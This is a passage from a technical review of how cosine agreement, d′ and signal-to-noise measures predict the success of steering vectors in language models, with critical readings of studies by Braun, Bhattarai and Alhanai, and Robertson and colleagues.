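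The results of Tan and colleagues support this. The more the unsteered model's behaviour differed between two prompt conditions, the lower the cosine between their vectors tended to be, with a rank correlation of −0.63 in Llama and −0.86 in Qwen. The difference in behaviour correlated much more weakly with transfer.

When two vectors with a low cosine have the same average effect, the next step is to compare their effects on each prompt. For example, both might raise the mean logit difference by 0.5 but lower the difference on 30% of prompts. If they lower it on the same prompts, they are interchangeable on that test, whatever their cosine. If the reversals are independent, both vectors will lower it on only about 9% of prompts, and they probably act on the model in different ways. The correlation between their changes across prompts, computed separately for each test condition, measures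 this agreement without further runs of the model.

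## How well agreement and separation predict steering

Steering tests are the most compute-intensive part of validation. Robertson and colleagues generated 100 responses for each combination of layer and strength they tried, had a judge model score them, and used about 4,000 GPU-hours in all. Directional agreement and the separation between positive and negative activations take seconds to compute once the activations are stored. Both predict steering well enough to rank behaviours, but not well enough to replace the steering test for a particular vector.

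### Two measures of separation

The discriminability index d′ is the distance between the average positive and the average negative projection on v, divided by the typical spread within a class:

d′ = |mean(p⁺) − mean(p⁻)| / √( (var(p⁺) + var(p⁻)) / 2 )

With equal class sizes, d′ is the absolute value of Cohen's d. In the three invented pairs from the first section, the positives project to 3.13, 3.58 and 4.47 and the negatives to 1.79, 1.34 and 1.34. The means differ by 2.24 and the variances are 0.47 and 0.07, so d′ is 4.3.

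Bhattarai and Alhanai use a signal-to-noise ratio that counts the spread in every direction:

SNR = |v|² / (tr Σ⁺ + tr Σ⁻)

Here tr Σ⁺ is the sum of the variances of all coordinates of the positive activations, and tr Σ⁻ is the same for the negatives. In the example, |v|² is 5 and the variances add up to 3.67, so the SNR is 1.36. If f is the share of the total variance that lies along v, the two measures are related by

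SNR = f × d′² / 2

In the example f is only 0.15, and in a language model it can be far smaller. With 4,096 coordinates that each have variance 1 and a v of length 4, d′ is 4, which is excellent, but the SNR is 0.002. A low SNR therefore doesn't mean that the classes overlap along v.

Both measures come out too high when computed on the pairs that produced v. For two sets of n unmatched texts with no real difference between them, a calculation (not from the papers) gives a d′ of about √(2D_eff/n) and an SNR of about 1/n, where D_eff is the effective number of dimensions of the activations. With 250 texts per class and 100 effective dimensions, noise alone gives a d′ of about 0.9. Matched pairs reduce the inflation because much of the noise cancels. Projecting held-out pairs on v and keeping the sign of the difference removes the inflation. For the SNR, one can replace |v|² with the dot product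 of the mean differences from two separate halves of the data.

### Agreement and d′ across 36 behaviours

Braun computed both agreement (the average full-mean cosine) and d′ for his 36 datasets in Llama 2 7B Chat, with 250 fitting pairs and 500 test prompts each. Datasets with higher agreement had a larger average change in the logit difference, higher steerability and fewer anti-steerable prompts, and so did datasets with higher d′. All of these rank correlations were statistically significant.

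In the six most steerable datasets, the average change was 2.1 to 3.2 logits, depending on the type of prompt used for fitting. In these datasets, 10% to 23% of the prompts moved the wrong way, compared with about half in the six least steerable datasets.

The lengths of the vectors show roughly how much agreement varied. The average pair difference was about twice as long as v in the most steerable datasets and more than four times as long in the least steerable. If the differences within a dataset have similar lengths, the average full-mean cosine is the inverse of this ratio, so the cosine was about 0.5 in the most steerable datasets and below 0.25 in the least steerable. The corresponding average pairwise cosines are about 0.25 and below 0.06.

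The inflation of the full-mean cosine hardly matters here. With 250 pairs, noise alone gives 0.06, well below most of these values. Every dataset also had the same number of pairs, so the inflation raised low values more than high ones but left their order nearly unchanged, and it can't have produced a rank correlation. It would matter when comparing datasets of different sizes, since 20 pairs of pure noise give 0.22, close to the values for Braun's least steerable behaviours.

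An appendix to the thesis ranks 36 datasets by steerability and lists how well vectors from small samples reproduced each dataset's direction. This measure rises with agreement, and its rank correlation with steerability, calculated from that list, is 0.74. There are clear exceptions, such as the dataset ranked 32nd for steerability, which has an average cosine of 0.90, as high as the datasets at the top.

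When the positive and negative prompts contain opposite instructions and no answer is filled in, the average cosine in the same list is at least 0.96 in all 36 datasets, and 0.99 in each of the six least steerable ones. Despite this near-perfect agreement, these vectors steered no more reliably than those from other prompt formats. Every positive prompt in a dataset contains the same instruction, which makes the pairs agree whether or not the model handles the behaviour consistently. Agreement can therefore rank behaviours within one prompt format, but it can't show which format gives the better vector.

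Braun also measured d′ along the directions found by a linear discriminant and by logistic regression. Along the discriminant, positives and negatives were almost completely separated even in datasets that steered badly. This separation is weak evidence about the behaviours, because he fitted and scored each classifier on the same 1,000 activations, and a linear classifier can separate those under almost any labelling.

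### Signal-to-noise across 38 datasets and six models

Bhattarai and Alhanai extended the comparison to Qwen, Gemma and Llama models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They used 26 datasets on personality and beliefs, five on truthfulness and seven on safety. They computed the vector and the separation measures on half of each dataset and measured steerability on the other half. Each combination of dataset and layer counted as one observation.

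They compared the SNR with three other measures. Alignment is the average full-mean cosine, the measure Braun used. Manifold capacity reflects how few random dimensions are enough to separate the two classes. Intrinsic dimension estimates how many directions the pair differences vary in locally. The table's first two columns give the range over the six models, and the last two give values pooled across them.

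| Measure | Pearson correlation with steerability | Rank correlation | Rank correlation, controlling for dataset | Rank correlation, controlling for layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNR | 0.69 to 0.82 | 0.62 to 0.79 | 0.56 | 0.72 |
| Alignment | 0.63 to 0.82 | 0.64 to 0.81 | 0.56 | 0.71 |
| Manifold capacity | 0.47 to 0.76 | 0.54 to 0.66 | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| Intrinsic dimension | 0.16 to 0.39 | −0.08 to 0.29 | 0.20 | −0.05 |

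By rank, the SNR and alignment predict differences between datasets (controlling for the layer) better than differences between layers (controlling for the dataset). Differences between datasets matter for predicting which behaviours will respond, and differences between layers matter for choosing where to steer. The Pearson correlation for the SNR is 0.74 with either control, so a few layers with extreme values may account for much of the correlation between layers.

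Alignment predicts steering slightly better than the SNR by rank correlation in all six models, although the paper calls the SNR the best predictor by both kinds of correlation. The differences between the two measures are at most 0.05, so there is no strong reason to prefer either.

The reported confidence intervals look too narrow, which suggests that the bootstrap treated the layers of one dataset as independent observations. For the SNR in Llama 3.1 8B, the correlation is 0.69 with an interval of 0.65 to 0.74. With one value for each of 38 independent datasets, the interval would be about 0.48 to 0.83.

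To find out why separation predicts steering, Bhattarai and Alhanai built artificial activations with a known true direction v₀. Each activation was a sum of v₀ and 20 to 120 background features, and the positives had, on average, more of v₀ than the negatives. They generated 400 pairs for each setting and measured recovery as the cosine between v and v₀. Over 6,000 runs, recovery had a rank correlation of 0.91 with the SNR and 0.90 with alignment. The number of active background features was only weakly related to either measure (−0.33). They conclude that separation predicts steering because it reflects how well v has recovered the true direction.

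Much of this result follows from arithmetic. If the background noise in the two members of a pair is independent, then approximately

recovery = √( 1 − 1/(n × SNR) )

With 400 pairs, recovery is 0.71 at an SNR of 0.005 and 0.94 at an SNR of 0.02. When the number of pairs is fixed, recovery depends only on the SNR, so it has to rise with it. The experiment confirms that a cleaner difference is easier to estimate, but it includes no steering and no confound. If the positives always had one answer letter and the negatives another, a high SNR could mean that v had recovered the letter.

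Estimation error is also too small to explain why Braun's vectors differ so much in how well they steer real models. Most of them, each computed from 250 pairs, should have a cosine of 0.95 or more with the direction that unlimited pairs would give.

### Alignment as a guide to layers

Robertson and colleagues use agreement to save search time. For each layer, they compute the average pairwise cosine of the differences at the last token of the prompt. They rank the layers by this value and search only the top 15. They build the steering vector from activations averaged over the response, because vectors built this way steered better.

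The search runs for 50 trials, each testing one combination of layer and strength, and uses the scores so far to choose the next combination. Across 20 concepts and three models, the unrestricted search needed an average of 13.7 trials to reach 95% of its best score. The restricted search needed 8.2, which the paper reports as a 39.8% reduction. Restricting the search changed the best score by an average of only 0.16 points out of 100.

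The restriction noticeably lowered the best score for 8 of the 60 combinations of model and concept, by up to 10.8 points. For the Golden Gate Bridge concept in Gemma 2 2B, agreement at the end of the prompt was highest in early layers, but steering worked best at layers 24 and 25. Most of the failures occurred where agreement at the end of the prompt and agreement over the response peaked at different layers, which researchers can check before steering. When the two profiles had a correlation below 0.2, searching the top 15 layers from both halved the number of failures.

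Searching fewer layers is faster however one picks them, so the comparison needs a baseline, such as a fixed block of 15 layers in the middle of the network. The paper's lists of best settings allow a rough check. In Gemma 3 27B, layers 28 to 42 contain the best layer for 19 of the 20 concepts. A 15-layer block contains it for 19 of 20 in Gemma 2 2B and 15 of 20 in Llama 3.3 70B. In total, the blocks contain the best layer in 53 of 60 cases (88%), compared with 75% for the top 15 layers by agreement. The blocks have an unfair advantage because I chose them after seeing the results, but they show that much of the saving might be available without measuring agreement.

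Agreement also didn't predict how well a concept could ultimately be steered. Robertson and colleagues note that concepts with similarly strong agreement had very different best scores, so they introduced concept granularity.

### Why there is no pass mark

A correlation of 0.75 is high for this kind of research but leaves a lot of uncertainty about a single vector. Suppose SNR and steerability are both roughly normal across datasets. If a dataset's SNR is one standard deviation above average, its steerability should be 0.75 standard deviations above average, with a 95% range from about −0.5 to 2.0, so it could easily be less steerable than a typical dataset. Of two datasets chosen at random, the one with the higher SNR will be more steerable about 77% of the time.

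The correlations also compare datasets or layers using one method of computing the vector, so they don't extend to comparisons between directions computed by different methods for the same behaviour. In Sadeghi and Becker's experiments, described in the section on steering tests, the directions that separated the classes best often steered worse than the mean difference. Choosing between a probe and a mean difference by d′ would therefore tend to select the one that steers worse.

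*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) gives another reason to read these measures as rankings of behaviours. It scores how accessible each concept is to a linear method. Scores from a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model correlated at 0.85 with the steering effect in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and at 0.88 with that in a larger Qwen model. Such scores are useful for screening concepts with little compute. But a score from one model cannot reveal errors in a vector computed from another, such as swapped labels or a badly chosen layer.

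Different measures may also contain the same information. *The Geometric Canary* (2026) compared measures of stability and separation across 69 models on synthetic data, using separate data for the measures and the steering test. A stability measure that uses the labels had a rank correlation of 0.89 with the steering effect, as did two standard measures of separation. After controlling for separation, the stability measure's correlation fell to 0.67, and that of a version that ignores the labels fell from 0.77 to 0.05. Stability and good separation together are therefore weaker evidence for a vector than two independent successes would be.

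*What Can We Actually Steer?* found no meaningful relationship, across 50 behaviours, between the size of the difference between positive and negative activations and how strongly the steered text expressed the behaviour. This shows that the length of v alone is a poor predictor in free text. It doesn't necessarily contradict the studies above, because this measure, unlike d′ and the SNR, doesn't divide the difference by the spread. The outcome was also the level of expression rather than the change from unsteered text, so a behaviour the model already showed could score high even if steering had no effect.

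### Common causes of separation and steering

Braun and, separately, Bhattarai and Alhanai acknowledge that a third factor could affect both steerability and the measures they correlate with it. Vector length may be one such factor. Steerability grows with |v|, and the SNR has |v|² in its numerator. Alignment is high when the differences don't cancel, which also makes v longer. Neither study rescaled its vectors to a common length.

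The length of v could account for a good part of the effect sizes in Braun's data. The difference vectors of individual pairs had similar lengths across datasets, but relative to them, v was at least twice as long in the most steerable datasets as in the least. At λ = 1, the vector added to the model's activations was therefore about twice as long. Length isn't the whole explanation, because Bhattarai and Alhanai found that on the personality datasets the SNR predicted steerability better than |v|² alone in five of six models.

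Vector length can't easily explain why some prompts move opposite to the intended direction, because length doesn't change the direction of a small push. The link between agreement and the share of these anti-steerable prompts is therefore better evidence that agreement predicts steering than the link between agreement and effect size. Rescaling all the vectors to the same length before steering would separate the effect of length from that of agreement.

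Another possible explanation is the answer format. Both studies used multiple-choice questions, recorded the activation at the answer, and tested the choice of answer. As described in earlier sections, a strong effect of the answer letter can lower agreement and cause reversals, so it could be the cause of both in these studies.

Braun's appendix contains some slight evidence of this. For the dataset ranked 34th, the cosines from small samples average 0.19 with a standard deviation of 0.65. Noise spread over many dimensions would make them vary far less. This suggests that the vectors from different samples point in opposite directions along one dominant axis, as they would if a small sample contained, by chance, more positive answers with one letter than with the other. For the same dataset, prompts with an instruction and no filled-in answer give a standard deviation of 0.01. Braun regards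 the letter bias that Tan and colleagues found as one case of a more general disagreement between pairs. Computing agreement separately for each letter would show how much of the disagreement remains.

Researchers who steer many behaviours in one model and one format can calibrate a measure for their own setting. They can fit the relationship between the measure and the steering effect on all behaviours but one, predict the effect for the one left out, and repeat this for each behaviour. The size of the errors shows whether the predictions are good enough to skip any tests. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) describes a plan for a similar analysis of features from sparse autoencoders. The plan is to predict the steering strength each feature needs, score the predictions by cross-validation, and compare them with the results of 1,000 random shuffles.

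### Whether hard behaviours have a usable direction

Braun and colleagues take low agreement and failed steering as signs that a behaviour has no coherent direction. Braun's thesis adds that such behaviours probably need a more flexible intervention than adding a constant vector. Robertson and colleagues think a useful direction often exists but takes a lot of searching to find. They reply that a study with a fixed layer and strength can't show whether the direction is missing or the setting was badly chosen.

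Their results for Gemma 3 27B support them. After the search, the best steering score was higher than the average score from instructing the model for 10 of the 20 concepts, and at most two points lower for another eight. It was more than two points lower for the remaining two, "evil" and the Golden Gate Bridge.

Results were less encouraging for the smaller Gemma model, Gemma 2 2B, where the best scores for "evil" and "self-deprecating" were 55 and 57. Because the score averages concept and coherence, fluent text with no trace of the concept gets about 50, so any useful steering effect was small. The scores are also slightly inflated, because the search and the final result used the same 100 questions. The paper's view that no single vector can represent the variation between questions is close to Braun's position.

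The two sides disagree partly because they measure different things. Braun counts the prompts on which steering has the opposite of the intended effect, while Robertson and colleagues average the scores over all questions. A vector could raise the average considerably and still fail on a third of the questions, so both descriptions could be true of the same behaviour.

Showing that a direction for the behaviour exists also requires testing on new prompts, because a vector can succeed on the prompts used to find it even if no such direction exists. In the small-push approximation from the previous section, if 250 prompts have linearly independent gradients in 4,096 dimensions, some vector raises the logit difference on all 250, whatever the behaviour is. A probe can classify random labels perfectly because of the same overfitting.

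A direct test would take Braun's least steerable datasets, choose the layer and strength on a selection set, and count the reversals on a test set. Tan and colleagues repeated the layer search on their worst datasets, and the result is evidence against a badly chosen layer being the cause for multiple-choice questions. The mean difference may still have been the wrong vector, so the test could also optimise a vector directly for the behaviour on many fitting prompts. If that vector caused few reversals on new prompts, then the mean difference had missed a usable direction. The case for a more flexible method would be much stronger if the optimised vector still caused reversals on nearly half of the new prompts at every layer.
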